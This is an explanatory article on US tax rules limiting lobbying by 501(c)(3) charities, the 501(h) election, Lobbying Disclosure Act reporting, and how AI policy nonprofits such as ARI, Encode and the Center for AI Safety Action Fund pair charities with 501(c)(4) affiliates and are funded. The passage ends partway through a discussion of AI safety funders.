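# 501(c)(3) lobbying limits and how US AI policy nonprofits are organised

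## How much may a US charity lobby, and what counts as lobbying?

A 501(c)(3) is a US charity that pays no federal income tax on its charitable income and whose donors can deduct their gifts. A donor taxed at 24% who gives $1,000 can cut their tax bill by up to $240. The name comes from the paragraph of the Internal Revenue Code that lists the qualifying purposes, among them religious, charitable, scientific and educational work. Universities, museums and churches use the form, as do many research groups that work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy.

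A 501(c)(3) is either a private foundation or a public charity. Private foundations usually get their money from one donor or family, and they pay a 20% tax on whatever they spend on lobbying, according to *Measuring lobbying by private foundations* from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Public charities may lobby within limits. Many people believe they can't lobby at all, and Alliance for Justice's factsheet for nonprofits, *Public Charities Can Lobby*, is meant to correct that belief.

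The tax advantages come with two conditions. Congress limited charities' lobbying in 1934. In 1954 it also banned them from taking part in election campaigns, a measure that Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, proposed on the Senate floor (Congressional Research Service, *501(c)(3)s and Campaign Activity*). The Supreme Court upheld the lobbying limit in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), reasoning that Congress need not subsidise lobbying through the tax system.

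A charity may not take part in political campaigns at all. According to the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*, a charity that gives to a campaign fund or makes a statement for or against a candidate risks losing its tax exemption and owing an excise tax. A charity can therefore criticise a senator's AI bill but cannot urge voters to remove the senator. Lobbying is allowed within limits, and the charity chooses how its lobbying is measured.

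### The substantial part test

By default, a public charity falls under the substantial part test, which says lobbying may be "no substantial part" of its activities. Neither Congress nor the IRS has set a numerical threshold for "substantial". The IRS considers the time that staff and volunteers spend on lobbying as well as the money. In *Seasongood* (1955), a federal appeals court accepted 5% as insubstantial, but later courts rejected a fixed percentage or combined it with a broader look at how much the lobbying mattered to the charity (Roady and Eney, *Advocacy by Section 501(c)(3) Organizations*, 2012). Roady and Eney describe the 5% as a share of the budget, while Political Law Briefing's *Lobbying*, a guide from the law firm Venable, treats it as a share of activities. Alliance for Justice reports that most tax practitioners regard 3–5% of overall activities as safe.

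The penalties are harsh for such a loose standard. A charity that lobbies excessively in a single year can lose its tax exemption, which makes all its income taxable. Sections 4911 and 4912 of the Internal Revenue Code add a 5% tax on that year's lobbying spending. Managers who agreed to the spending knowing that the charity would probably lose its exemption owe another 5%.

### The 501(h) election

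Congress knew of these complaints, including the fear that a vague rule invited selective enforcement, and in 1976 it created an alternative. Under section 501(h), a public charity other than a church can choose to have its lobbying judged only by how much it spends. It does this by filing the short Form 5768 at any point in the tax year. The choice covers that whole year and every later one until the charity revokes it.

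The limit depends on "exempt purpose expenditures", which is roughly everything the charity spends on its mission, including administration and the lobbying itself, but not the costs of a separate fundraising unit or of outside fundraisers. The charity may spend on lobbying:

- 20% of the first $500,000;
- 15% of the next $500,000;
- 10% of the next $500,000;
- 5% of everything above $1.5 million, until the limit reaches $1 million.

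A charity hits that cap when its spending reaches $17 million. Charities may spend their whole limit on direct lobbying, meaning communication with legislators, but only up to a quarter of it on grassroots lobbying, meaning appeals to the public to contact legislators.

| Exempt-purpose spending | Lobbying limit | Share of spending | Grassroots part |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% | $25,000 |
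| $1 million | $175,000 | 17.5% | $43,750 |
| $1.6 million | $230,000 | 14.4% | $57,500 |
| $10 million | $650,000 | 6.5% | $162,500 |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% | $250,000 |
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% | $250,000 |

A charity that spends $1.6 million gets $100,000, $75,000 and $50,000 of lobbying allowance from its first $1.5 million and $5,000 from the last $100,000, for a total of $230,000. If it spends $300,000 on lobbying in one year, all of it direct, it exceeds its limit by $70,000 and owes a 25% tax on the excess, or $17,500. If $140,000 of that $300,000 goes to grassroots appeals instead, the charity exceeds its overall limit by $70,000 and its $57,500 grassroots limit by $82,500. The tax applies to the larger excess, so the charity owes $20,625.

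Paying the tax does not by itself endanger the exemption. Under the Treasury regulation that FindLaw reproduces, an established charity loses its exemption when its lobbying over four years exceeds 150% of its combined limits for that period. If the example charity's spending stays steady, its limits over four years total $920,000 and the ceiling is $1.38 million. It could spend $300,000 a year on direct lobbying, pay $17,500 in tax each year, and keep its exemption.

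The grassroots limit has its own 150% ceiling, which is much easier to hit. In one example in the regulation, a charity spent $470,000 on lobbying over four years, far below its overall ceiling of $870,000. But $220,000 of that was grassroots spending, $2,500 more than the grassroots ceiling of $217,500, so the charity lost its exemption for the following year and had to reapply to get it back.

The election is usually better for small and medium-sized groups. A charity with a $1 million budget can spend up to a definite limit of 17.5% of it on lobbying, compared with 3–5% under the cautious rule of thumb for the default test. Only spending counts towards the election's limit, so volunteers can lobby as much as they like if the charity spends no money on them.

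Large charities are in a different position, because Congress never indexed the limits for inflation. The cap is still $1 million, as it was in 1976, when that sum bought more than five times as much. A charity that spends $50 million a year can therefore spend at most 2% of it on lobbying. The practitioners' 3–5% would suggest roughly $1.5–2.5 million, if a share of activities is treated as a share of spending. The two approaches give the same limit somewhere between $20 million and $33 million of spending. Roady and Eney note that some larger organisations stay with the vague test because of the cap. A charity cannot get round the cap simply by splitting into several. If one charity's board can control another's decisions on legislation, or one charity's governing documents bind it to another's decisions on legislation, the U.S. Code applies the limits to the group as if it were one organisation.

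The election also leaves in place another rule, which may matter more to some AI groups than the spending limits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019), a group cannot be a 501(c)(3) if its main objective can be achieved only by passing or defeating legislation and it campaigns for that objective instead of publishing nonpartisan research. An organisation that exists to campaign for a statutory ban on superintelligent AI would seem to fit that description however little it spends, while a research institute that studies AI risk and sometimes backs a bill would not. The campaigning organisation could still qualify as a 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation, which may lobby without limit for its purpose but whose donors get no charitable deduction.

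### Direct and grassroots lobbying

Much advocacy, meaning any effort to win support for a policy, does not legally count as lobbying. The Treasury regulation *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* (eCFR) defines lobbying for charities that have made the election.

A charity lobbies directly when it communicates with a legislator, a legislator's staff, or another official who may help formulate legislation, and the communication refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. If the recipient works outside the legislature, the communication's principal purpose must also be to influence legislation. A letter asking a congresswoman to write to an agency about its proposed regulations is not direct lobbying, because regulations are not legislation.

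"Specific legislation" includes bills already introduced and any other specific proposal that the charity supports or opposes. A newsletter urging State A to copy a law from State Z therefore refers to specific legislation, even if nobody in State A has introduced a bill. The term also covers Senate votes on nominees, and treaties once the President's representatives begin to negotiate them, which is relevant to groups that want an international agreement on AI. Local councils count as legislatures, but courts, agencies, school boards and zoning boards do not. A charity that argues against a data centre before the zoning board is not lobbying, but it may be if it makes the same argument to the county council and asks for an ordinance.

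Grassroots lobbying also requires specific legislation and a view on it, but the audience is the public and there must be a call to action. A communication contains one if it does any of the following:

- urges people to contact a legislator, or an official who helps to make legislation;
- gives a legislator's address, telephone number or similar details;
- supplies a petition, postcard or similar material to send;
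- identifies a legislator who will vote on the bill as opposed, undecided, the reader's own representative or a member of the committee considering it.

If a charity praises a bill to the public without a call to action, none of the cost counts as grassroots lobbying, even if the message reaches a million readers. Roady and Eney give a sample full-page newspaper advertisement arguing that Congress should say "NO" to a named wetlands bill. It doesn't meet the definition because it never urges readers to do anything about the bill. In the preamble to the final rules, the IRS's *Grass Roots Lobbying by Public Charities and Private Foundations* (1990), the Treasury called this standard "very lenient" but kept it.

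An additional rule covers paid advertising in the mass media. The IRS presumes that an advertisement is grassroots lobbying if it runs within two weeks before a vote on highly publicised legislation, takes a view on the subject of the legislation, and either refers to the bill or encourages people to contact legislators. The charity can rebut the presumption by showing that it regularly runs such advertisements or that the timing was unrelated to the vote. The rule lists television, radio, billboards and general newspapers and magazines, but not the internet.

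For a charity under the substantial part test, advocating the adoption or rejection of legislation counts as lobbying even without a call to action.

### What the exceptions protect

Policy research depends on the exception for **nonpartisan analysis**. A study can discuss a pending bill and conclude that Congress should pass it, so long as it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. The charity must not distribute it only to people on one side of the issue. In the regulation's examples, a report that covers the costs and benefits of pesticides and then calls for prompt regulation qualifies, but a fact sheet that cites only the experiments supporting its conclusion does not. A balanced study may name the undecided senators on the committee, but it loses the exception if it ends by telling readers to write to them.

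**Technical advice.** A charity may answer a written request from a legislative committee, and may give its opinion of the bill if the committee asks for it or if the opinion bears directly on what the committee requested. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012) requires the request to come in the name of the committee and the answer to be available to every member. A phone call from a senator's staff or a signed letter from the senator is not enough. Roady and Eney observe that congressional staff know the rule and are generally willing to issue a suitable invitation, so it is less of an obstacle for hearings than it may appear.

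Under the self-defence exception, a charity may lobby legislators directly about its own existence, powers, duties, tax-exempt status or the deductibility of gifts to it without using any of its lobbying allowance. For example, it could urge them to reject a bill to abolish the charitable deduction. The exception does not cover funding for its programmes, so if an AI research charity urges a legislature to keep funding a project it works on, that counts as lobbying.

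General discussion of a social problem also does not count as lobbying, even when Congress is considering bills on the subject, as long as it does not address the merits of a specific proposal or urge people to contact legislators.

The reuse rule addresses the obvious loophole of writing a report as research and then mailing it out with a plea to call Congress. If a charity prepared material on specific legislation primarily for lobbying, and later sends it out with a direct call to action, the cost of preparing it also counts as grassroots spending. Only costs paid in the six months before that first use count. In the regulation's example, a charity pays $1,000 for a report in January and $500 in February, then first uses it in a campaign on 1 August, so only the $500 counts.

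A charity can avoid the problem by giving the report a substantial ordinary distribution, for instance to universities and newspapers, before the campaign or at the same time. For a balanced study, the benchmark is how similar research normally circulates. For a one-sided paper, the ordinary distribution must be at least as wide as the lobbying one. After that, only the mailing and the covering letter count as grassroots costs. The rule never turns research into *direct* lobbying. If an unrelated group uses the report in its own campaign, the IRS needs clear and convincing evidence of cooperation or collusion before it can charge the cost to the charity that wrote it. That protection does not apply if the group is related to the charity, as a sister 501(c)(4) is.

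### Six cases from AI policy

Applied to a charity that has made the 501(h) election, the rules sort some typical AI policy work as follows.

| Activity | Result | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| A balanced report on an AI bill that concludes Congress should pass it | Not lobbying | Adding "write to your senator" |
| Draft legislative text, which the charity supports, sent to a Senate office | Direct lobbying | A written request from the committee, with the answer open to all its members |
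| An email asking the public to call Congress about a named bill | Grassroots lobbying | Sending it only to the charity's genuine members, which makes it direct lobbying |
| A comment to an agency on a proposed AI rule | Not lobbying | Pressing the agency to support a bill |
| An open letter on AI risk that names no bill | Not lobbying | Setting out a specific legislative proposal and urging readers to press Congress for it |
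| A leaflet urging a "no" vote on a data-centre ballot measure | Direct lobbying | A full and fair account of both sides |

The draft text is probably the case people are most likely to misjudge, because helping a Senate office with wording can feel like technical assistance to a researcher, and the office may well have requested it. But a request from one office does not meet the committee rule, and it makes no difference that nobody has introduced the text as a bill. A charity that supplied wording without taking a position on it might argue that it had expressed no view, but that would be hard to argue about its own proposal.

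Whether an open letter counts as lobbying depends largely on how specific it is. The regulation gives the example of a leaflet that asks readers to send their legislators a coupon reading "I support a drug-free America". This is not lobbying, despite the call to action, because the phrase does not refer to any particular proposal. A letter urging Congress to take AI risk seriously seems similar. A letter urging Congress to require licences for models above a stated size appears to make a specific legislative proposal, and if the charity sends it to members of Congress, it is direct lobbying even without a call to action.

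The ballot leaflet counts as direct lobbying because the voters in a referendum act as the legislature. The charity can therefore spend up to its whole lobbying limit on such messages, instead of only the quarter allowed for grassroots lobbying. A measure becomes specific legislation as soon as its backers start circulating the petition.

The cost of a lobbying activity includes research, drafting, staff time and a share of overheads, as well as printing and postage. If an activity is only partly lobbying, the charity divides the cost. In an example from Alliance for Justice, a director who spends three days of a four-day Washington trip at an educational conference and one day lobbying would usually record a quarter of the travel costs as lobbying.

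### The Lobbying Disclosure Act

A charity that lobbies in Washington may also have to register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), a federal law that requires disclosure but does not limit lobbying. An organisation with its own lobbyists must register if its lobbying expenses exceed $16,000 in a quarter and it has an employee who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20% of their working time on lobbying over a three-month period. The $16,000 threshold has applied since January 2025 and changes with inflation every four years. Registered organisations report their lobbying spending to Congress each quarter.

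The LDA's own definition of lobbying covers contacts with members of Congress, their staff and senior executive officials about regulations, executive orders and federal grants as well as bills. A private meeting with a White House official about an AI executive order is therefore a lobbying contact under the LDA but not lobbying under tax law. The LDA exempts testimony to a congressional committee, public comments on proposed rules, and written information that a covered official has requested. Because an individual senator is a covered official, a charity's written reply to a senator's request can be exempt from the LDA, even though the request doesn't change how tax law treats the reply.

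The larger gap in the totals arises because the LDA leaves out state and grassroots lobbying. A charity might spend $50,000 on direct lobbying in Congress, $100,000 on a bill in California and $50,000 on emails asking the public to call their representatives. Its tax-law total, which it reports on its annual return, would be $200,000. Its LDA total could be $50,000, plus the cost of any meetings with officials about regulations. Political Law Briefing notes that charities may use the tax-law figure in their LDA reports to save on record-keeping, but that those wary of reporting a high number may prefer to keep two sets of records. Two groups with identical programmes can therefore report quite different sums in the federal lobbying database.

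## Why do AI policy groups set up a separate 501(c)(4), and how do the two halves work?

A charity that needs to lobby beyond its limit, or to work on elections, must do so through a second organisation. The usual choice is a 501(c)(4), which, like a charity, pays no income tax on the gifts it receives. It can lobby without limit as long as the lobbying serves its purpose. *Lobbying Issues*, a 1990s article for IRS staff by Kindell and Reilly, explains that lobbying can even be its only activity. A 501(c)(4) that exists to make AI safer could spend its entire budget lobbying on one AI bill, but not on a campaign about sugar tariffs.

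A 501(c)(4) may also take part in elections, as long as this is not its primary activity. The IRS has never defined "primary" as a percentage. Many lawyers take it to mean less than half of the organisation's activity, and cautious ones advise staying well below that. Federal election law still forbids a 501(c)(4) corporation to give money to candidates for Congress, but since *Citizens United* (2010) it can pay for its own advertisements supporting them. It owes 21% tax on its campaign spending or its investment income, whichever is smaller. A group that spends $200,000 on such advertisements and earns $10,000 in interest pays about $2,100.

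Donors to a 501(c)(4) cannot deduct their gifts. A 501(c)(4) that lobbies also cannot receive federal awards, grants or loans, under a provision of the Lobbying Disclosure Act that Kindell and Reilly describe. An AI research group whose 501(c)(4) lobbies would therefore need to apply for a National Science Foundation grant through its 501(c)(3) charity.

Under a tax rule in force since 1976, most charities that lose their exemption through excessive lobbying cannot become 501(c)(4)s afterwards. A charity that expects to lobby heavily should therefore set up a separate 501(c)(4) before it goes over the limit.

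### The Supreme Court case behind the pair

Taxation With Representation was a nonprofit that promoted its view of the public interest in federal tax policy. It took over the work of a charity that published and litigated and a 501(c)(4) that lobbied, and applied to become a single 501(c)(3). The IRS refused because lobbying would be a substantial part of the group's work. The group sued, arguing that the limit on lobbying penalised free speech and that it was unfair for veterans' organisations to lobby freely while receiving deductible gifts.

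In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the government. Justice William Rehnquist's opinion compared tax exemption and deductibility to a cash grant, and held that Congress could withhold that grant without infringing anyone's right to lobby. It also held that Congress could make an exception to reward veterans. Rehnquist noted that the group could return to having two organisations. As far as the Court could tell, the IRS required only that the two be separately incorporated and keep records showing that deductible gifts did not pay for lobbying.

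The idea that taxpayers should not fund lobbying is older than the statute. Kindell and Reilly trace it to *Slee v. Commissioner* (1930), in which Judge Learned Hand disallowed a deduction for gifts to the American Birth Control League because nothing showed that the League lobbied only to free its medical work from legal obstacles. Hand wrote that in political controversies "the Treasury stands aside".

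Justice Harry Blackmun, writing also for Justices Brennan and Marshall, agreed with the result in *Regan* but thought it depended on the 501(c)(4) affiliate. Blackmun argued that the charity rule alone would be unconstitutional, because a group that lobbied substantially would lose the tax benefits for all its other work as well. The affiliate avoids this problem by letting the charity express its views on legislation while keeping those benefits, but only if the charity can control what the affiliate says. Blackmun therefore warned the IRS against adding restrictions that would isolate the two organisations from each other.

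That concurrence is not binding, but the Court reasoned similarly a year later in *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984). It struck down a ban on editorials by publicly funded broadcasters, partly because a station could not use private money to editorialise through an affiliate.

### Keeping the two apart

A group that wants both a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4) needs two corporations, each with its own charter, tax number, bank account, board minutes and annual return. The boards may overlap, even completely, but many lawyers suggest that some directors sit on only one, so that somebody can represent the charity's interests when the two organisations make a contract.

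The same people can work for both organisations if they record their hours. If an analyst costs the charity $150,000 a year in pay and benefits and spends 30% of their time lobbying for the 501(c)(4), the 501(c)(4) owes the charity $45,000, plus a fair share of rent, software and administration. A written cost-sharing agreement sets out how to calculate this. The 501(c)(4) can generally help the charity for free, but the charity must charge the 501(c)(4) at least fair value for what it provides.

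The charity can also make grants to its affiliate. A careful grant agreement restricts the money to a charitable project, such as a balanced study of AI incidents, and requires the affiliate to report how it spends the money. The agreement also bars lobbying, unless the charity is willing to count the money against its own lobbying limit, and always bars election work.

Separate names, letterheads, email signatures and web pages help show which organisation is speaking. A researcher who visits a Senate office on the affiliate's behalf should say so and record the time on the affiliate's timesheet.

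A charity that subsidises its affiliate can exceed its lobbying limit without doing any lobbying itself. For example, a charity that spends $1 million a year and has made the 501(h) election might give its affiliate $100,000 with no restrictions. If the affiliate spends $60,000 on grassroots lobbying and $200,000 on direct lobbying that year, the charity has to report $60,000 of grassroots lobbying and $40,000 of direct lobbying, because Treasury regulations treat the gift as paying for the grassroots work first. The total is well inside the charity's overall limit of $175,000, but the grassroots part is $16,250 over the $43,750 allowed, so the charity owes $4,062.50 in tax.

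Free staff time and cheap office space can have the same effect. Election work is riskier, because the charity can lose its exemption if any of its money pays for the affiliate's campaign advertisements. If the two organisations are separate only on paper, the IRS can argue that everything the affiliate does is the charity's own activity.

### When one charity is enough

A second organisation means legal fees, another tax return and a lot of timekeeping. Many research groups can avoid these by making the 501(h) election. The $175,000 that a charity spending $1 million could then use for lobbying would probably cover a full-time lobbyist and some overheads. A 501(c)(4) affiliate is worthwhile for a group that wants to run large grassroots campaigns, take part in elections or lobby more than the formula permits. A group whose main aim is to pass a particular law can hardly avoid setting one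 up.

Some groups have no corporation of their own and operate inside another charity, an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, has a fiscal sponsor, according to *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the most common form of sponsorship, the project is legally part of the sponsor, so its lobbying counts towards the sponsor's limit.

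This can shrink a project's lobbying allowance considerably. If a sponsor has 20 projects that each spend $2.5 million a year, its total spending is $50 million and its lobbying limit is $1 million, or $50,000 per project if divided equally. As an independent charity, each project could spend $275,000 on lobbying. Sponsors can divide the allowance unequally, but a project that plans to lobby should ask about its share before joining. In another form of sponsorship, the project has its own corporation and receives restricted grants from the sponsor. Lobbying it funds with money from elsewhere then doesn't count against the sponsor's limit.

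### How AI policy groups have done it

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research charity, added a 501(c)(4) for lobbying, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The fund's priorities include chip manufacturing, the security of computing hardware and international cooperation on AI. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, a summary of tax filings, dates the fund's formation to July 2023. The fund registered to lobby that September, and by the end of the year it had raised $718,870, spent $139,139 and hired two employees. Its unpaid president was Dan Hendrycks, who also directs the charity.

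The Action Fund shares most of the charity's name, and a charity could do much of the work the fund lists as its approach, such as convening experts and educating policymakers. The legal difference is that a charity can do only a limited amount of lobbying, such as asking a senator to vote for a bill.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) set up its lobbying organisation first. Brad Carson, a former congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded it as a 501(c)(4) in late 2023, according to ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. At its public launch in March 2024, Carson and Gastfriend (2024) said in *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* that its money came from individuals and not from industry. ARI now also lists organisations among its donors but still refuses corporate money.

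Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has a charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI). ARI's *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy* says that ARI lobbies and does political work, while CRI develops policy ideas and runs educational programmes. The two may share resources under a formal legal agreement, but donations to each fund only its own activities.

According to tax-return data on Siviq, a nonprofit database, ARI owed CRI $110,283 at the end of 2024. The debt could come from unpaid bills for shared staff or offices, or from a loan. Either way, ARI has to repay it, because CRI, the charity, would be subsidising ARI if it never collected the money.

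ARI also needs the split because of how much it lobbies. It spent about $2.6 million in 2024, and Siviq puts CRI's spending at $954,332. A single charity with their combined spending could have put up to about $327,000 into lobbying that year, but ARI reported $230,000 of federal lobbying in the third quarter alone.

ARI has since added an election arm, ARI PAC (2026), which is a political action committee (a registered fund for election spending). Gastfriend signed its June 2026 report to the Federal Election Commission. Other groups focus more on elections. One is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) with three linked committees, which is the subject of Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

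The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has a 501(c)(4) but also reports lobbying in its own name. This is legal because a charity with an affiliate keeps its own lobbying allowance. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, lists the institute's 501(c)(4) as an option for donors. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank on science and innovation policy, has a lobbying counterpart called IFP Action. The Center for AI Policy started as a 501(c)(4) with no affiliated charity.

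### Encode

Encode began in 2020 as Encode Justice, a student network Sneha Revanur founded at 15 to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments. Voters rejected the measure, and the network spread to students in other states and countries.

Encode is now a professional lobbying group. It describes itself as a small advocacy team and lists ten people, most of them in Washington. It formally sponsored California's SB 53, which requires frontier AI companies to be transparent about safety and protects whistleblowers. Encode says it also helped pass similar laws in New York and Illinois.

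Its federal registration, under the name Encode AI Corporation, took effect in March 2025. In its report for the second quarter, Encode AI Corporation (2025) put its lobbying expenses at $50,000. The two lobbyists named, Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen, are now its co-executive directors. They worked on three main subjects:

- the annual defence authorisation bill, including a programme on AI reliability at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and safeguards against weapons of mass destruction in defence purchasing;
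- the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which at that stage contained a provision to block state AI laws;
- the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent.

Encode has since hired two outside lobbying firms, HillNorth and TheGroup DC. Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation*, which summarises HillNorth's filings, shows no spending in the latest one. A separate Congress.wiki entry lists $90,000 over three filings for TheGroup DC.

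Public evidence of Encode's tax status is limited. The first of those summaries calls it a 501(c)(4), and the donors' discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum lists it among 501(c)(4) options. But neither source is an IRS record, and Encode's homepage doesn't mention its tax status or a charitable arm.

Its lobbying report lists no affiliated organisations, but this is weak evidence that no charity exists. Filers have to list only entities that contribute more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and help to plan or supervise it. ARI has a charity, and its report for the third quarter of 2024 lists no affiliated organisations either.

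Encode's supporters include the Heising-Simons Foundation, a private foundation, and the Future of Life Institute. Their grants could have gone to a charitable arm or a fiscal sponsor, perhaps during Encode's student years, but both donors can also make restricted grants to a 501(c)(4). Encode is therefore probably a 501(c)(4) today, and there is no good evidence that it has a partner 501(c)(3).

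### How much do they spend on lobbying?

*Stop donating to AI safety research* argues that donors should move money from research charities to lobbying groups. As evidence, it says the AI industry spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the biggest AI safety 501(c)(4) (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund) spent $310,000.

It is hard to reconcile with ARI's filings. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported $230,000 for one quarter, which is equivalent to $920,000 a year. Legis1, a political news service, puts ARI's lobbying at $2.81 million from April 2024 to about March 2026. Its article needs some caution because it says that two lobbyists ARI had hired had no experience in Congress, while Neil Hill Global Strategies' *Lobbying Registration* lists Senate jobs for both. Legis1's total may also count some money twice, since organisations with their own lobbyists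 include outside firms' fees in their reports, and Legis1 lists $980,000 of such fees. Subtracting all of those fees still leaves $1.83 million over two years, or more than $900,000 a year.

The post's claim therefore holds only if ARI is not an AI safety group. ARI works on a wider range of issues, but the post treats a $3 million grant to ARI as a rare case of an AI safety funder backing a 501(c)(4). With ARI included, the industry outspent the largest safety group by roughly 110 to 1 instead of more than 300 to 1.

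The table compares the three groups' reported lobbying with the 501(h) formula. The annual figures for ARI and Encode are one quarter's amount multiplied by four, so they are only rough estimates.

| Organisation | Reported federal lobbying | Yearly rate | Spending a charity would need for that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | $50,000 (second quarter of 2025) | $200,000 | $1.25 million |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $310,000 (2025) | $310,000 | $3.2 million |
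| ARI | $230,000 (third quarter of 2024) | $920,000 | $15.4 million |

ARI and Encode both used the LDA's definitions, so their figures are comparable with each other, but the figures are an imperfect guide to what a charity would have to count as lobbying under tax law. The LDA's omission of state lobbying matters most for Encode, whose best-known victories were in California, New York and Illinois.

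## Who can pay for lobbying, and why did the Center for AI Policy close?

A 501(c)(4)'s freedom to lobby is of little use without donors who are free to pay for lobbying, and a lot of American charitable money is held by foundations and funds that are not free to do so.

### What each kind of donor can give

Private foundations have the least freedom to pay for lobbying. If a foundation gives a group $100,000 on the understanding that the group will spend it on lobbying, the foundation owes the 20% tax on lobbying, or $20,000. PolicyRisk's *§4945 Taxes on Taxable Expenditures* adds that managers who knowingly agreed to the payment owe another 5%, and that the foundation owes a further 100% if it doesn't correct the payment in time.

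Foundations can still support charities that lobby. According to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a foundation owes no tax on a general support grant to a public charity, even if the charity later spends the money on lobbying, as long as the grant was not earmarked for lobbying. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, this rule applies whether or not the charity has made the 501(h) election.

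According to the IRS's *Specific project grants*, a foundation's grant for a particular project can be no larger than the part of the project's budget that is not for lobbying. If a project costs $200,000 and $20,000 of that is for lobbying, one foundation can give up to $180,000. The limit applies to each foundation separately, so two foundations could give $100,000 each and cover the whole budget.

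Some foundations forbid their grantees to lobby even when the law doesn't require it. Alliance for Justice's *Grants and Lobbying What Funders Need Grantees to Know* (2024) calls such clauses "unnecessarily restrictive". An IRS letter says a foundation needs one only if the grantee is not a public charity.

A 501(c)(4) is such an organisation, and a foundation that gives it a grant must exercise "expenditure responsibility", which means vetting the grantee, signing a written agreement, collecting reports on the spending and telling the IRS about the grant. The agreement must rule out lobbying and election work. A foundation could therefore pay a 501(c)(4) for research, but not for lobbying Congress to pass a bill.

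A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor gets a tax deduction when paying money in, and later recommends where the charity should send it. Section 4966 of the Internal Revenue Code lets these accounts give to a 501(c)(4) on much the same terms as a foundation, but many of the charities that run them refuse to. Employer matching schemes also tend to exclude 501(c)(4)s, by company policy. *Stop donating to AI safety research* overstates the legal obstacle when it describes most donor-advised funds and matching schemes as "structurally barred" from significant giving to 501(c)(4)s, though the description may be accurate in practice.

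Individuals and companies can give a 501(c)(4) any amount without owing gift tax, but they can't deduct the gift. Some rich donors give through their own limited liability company (LLC), because an LLC can fund research, lobbying and election work without the taxes that apply to foundations. However, donors can deduct only what the LLC gives to charities, not the money they put into it.

| Donor | To the charity | To the 501(c)(4) |
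|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | General support, or project grants up to the non-lobbying budget | Restricted grants for charitable work, with expenditure responsibility |
| Donor-advised fund | Ordinary grants | Similar terms to a foundation, but many sponsors refuse |
| Employer matching | Usually available | Usually unavailable |
| Individual | Any amount, deductible within limits | Any amount, no deduction |
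| Company or donor's LLC | Any amount, deductible within limits | Any amount, no charitable deduction |

The choice of how to give is hard for a donor to reverse. For example, someone who moves $10 million of shares into a donor-advised fund to get a tax deduction this year cannot later take the money back to spend on lobbying.

### The donor's arithmetic

Because gifts to charities are deductible, a donor who switches to a 501(c)(4) can give less for the same personal cost. *Stop donating to AI safety research* works this out under the rules that took effect in 2026, for a donor with $5 million of income who would otherwise give $1 million in cash to a charity:

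- The first 0.5% of income given away, or $25,000, earns no deduction.
- The other $975,000 saves federal tax at 35%, or $341,250.
- The gift therefore costs the donor $658,750, and a gift of that size to a 501(c)(4) would cost the same.

Under section 170 of the Code, individuals who itemise can now deduct only the part of their yearly charitable giving that exceeds 0.5% of their "contribution base", which for most people is their adjusted gross income. The 35% cap comes from section 68, which reduces itemised deductions by 2/37 for people in the 37% tax bracket. In this example, it removes about $52,703 of the $975,000, and 37% of the remainder is $341,250.

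For this donor, the 501(c)(4) is the better choice if a dollar there does more good than $1.52 at the charity. The gap is smaller for people with lower incomes. A donor who earns $200,000, itemises deductions and pays tax at 24% saves $2,160 by giving $10,000 to charity, so a $7,840 gift to a 501(c)(4) would cost the same. Most Americans do not itemise. From 2026, a single person who takes the standard deduction can deduct only $1,000 of cash gifts, which saves $240 at a 24% tax rate.

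The post also describes an engineer with $3 million of income who gives $15,000. That is exactly 0.5% of income, so the engineer gets no deduction and both kinds of gift cost the same. But the floor applies to the year's total charitable giving. If the engineer has already given $15,000 to other charities, the next charitable gift is fully deductible, subject to the 35% cap.

The result is different for gifts of shares, a caveat the post includes without figures. Suppose the $5 million donor gives a charity $1 million of shares that cost almost nothing and that they have held for more than a year. Selling the shares would have left $762,000 after about $238,000 in federal capital gains tax. Giving them to the charity avoids that tax and saves $341,250 through the deduction, so the gift costs the donor $420,750. For the same cost, the donor could give a 501(c)(4) about $552,000 of shares,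 also without paying capital gains tax, or sell shares first and give only $420,750 in cash. State taxes would change all these figures.

### How the main AI safety funders behave

The field's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Open Philanthropy announced grants of $3 million each, over two years, to ARI, the 501(c)(4) (*Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support*), and to its partner charity (*Center for Responsible Innovation General Support*). The ARI grant was general support for an organisation that lobbies heavily, so it presumably did not come from a private foundation.

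That grant seems to be an exception. *Stop donating to AI safety research* counted three policy grants, none to a 501(c)(4), among the 158 AI grants that Coefficient Giving listed for 2025. A reader pointed out several more, including one to the Center for a New American Security, but these too appear to have gone to charities. Redwood Research, a technical safety charity, received $36.6 million in a single grant. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which had a January 2026 deadline, offered money for AI governance research, training programmes and general support for organisations.

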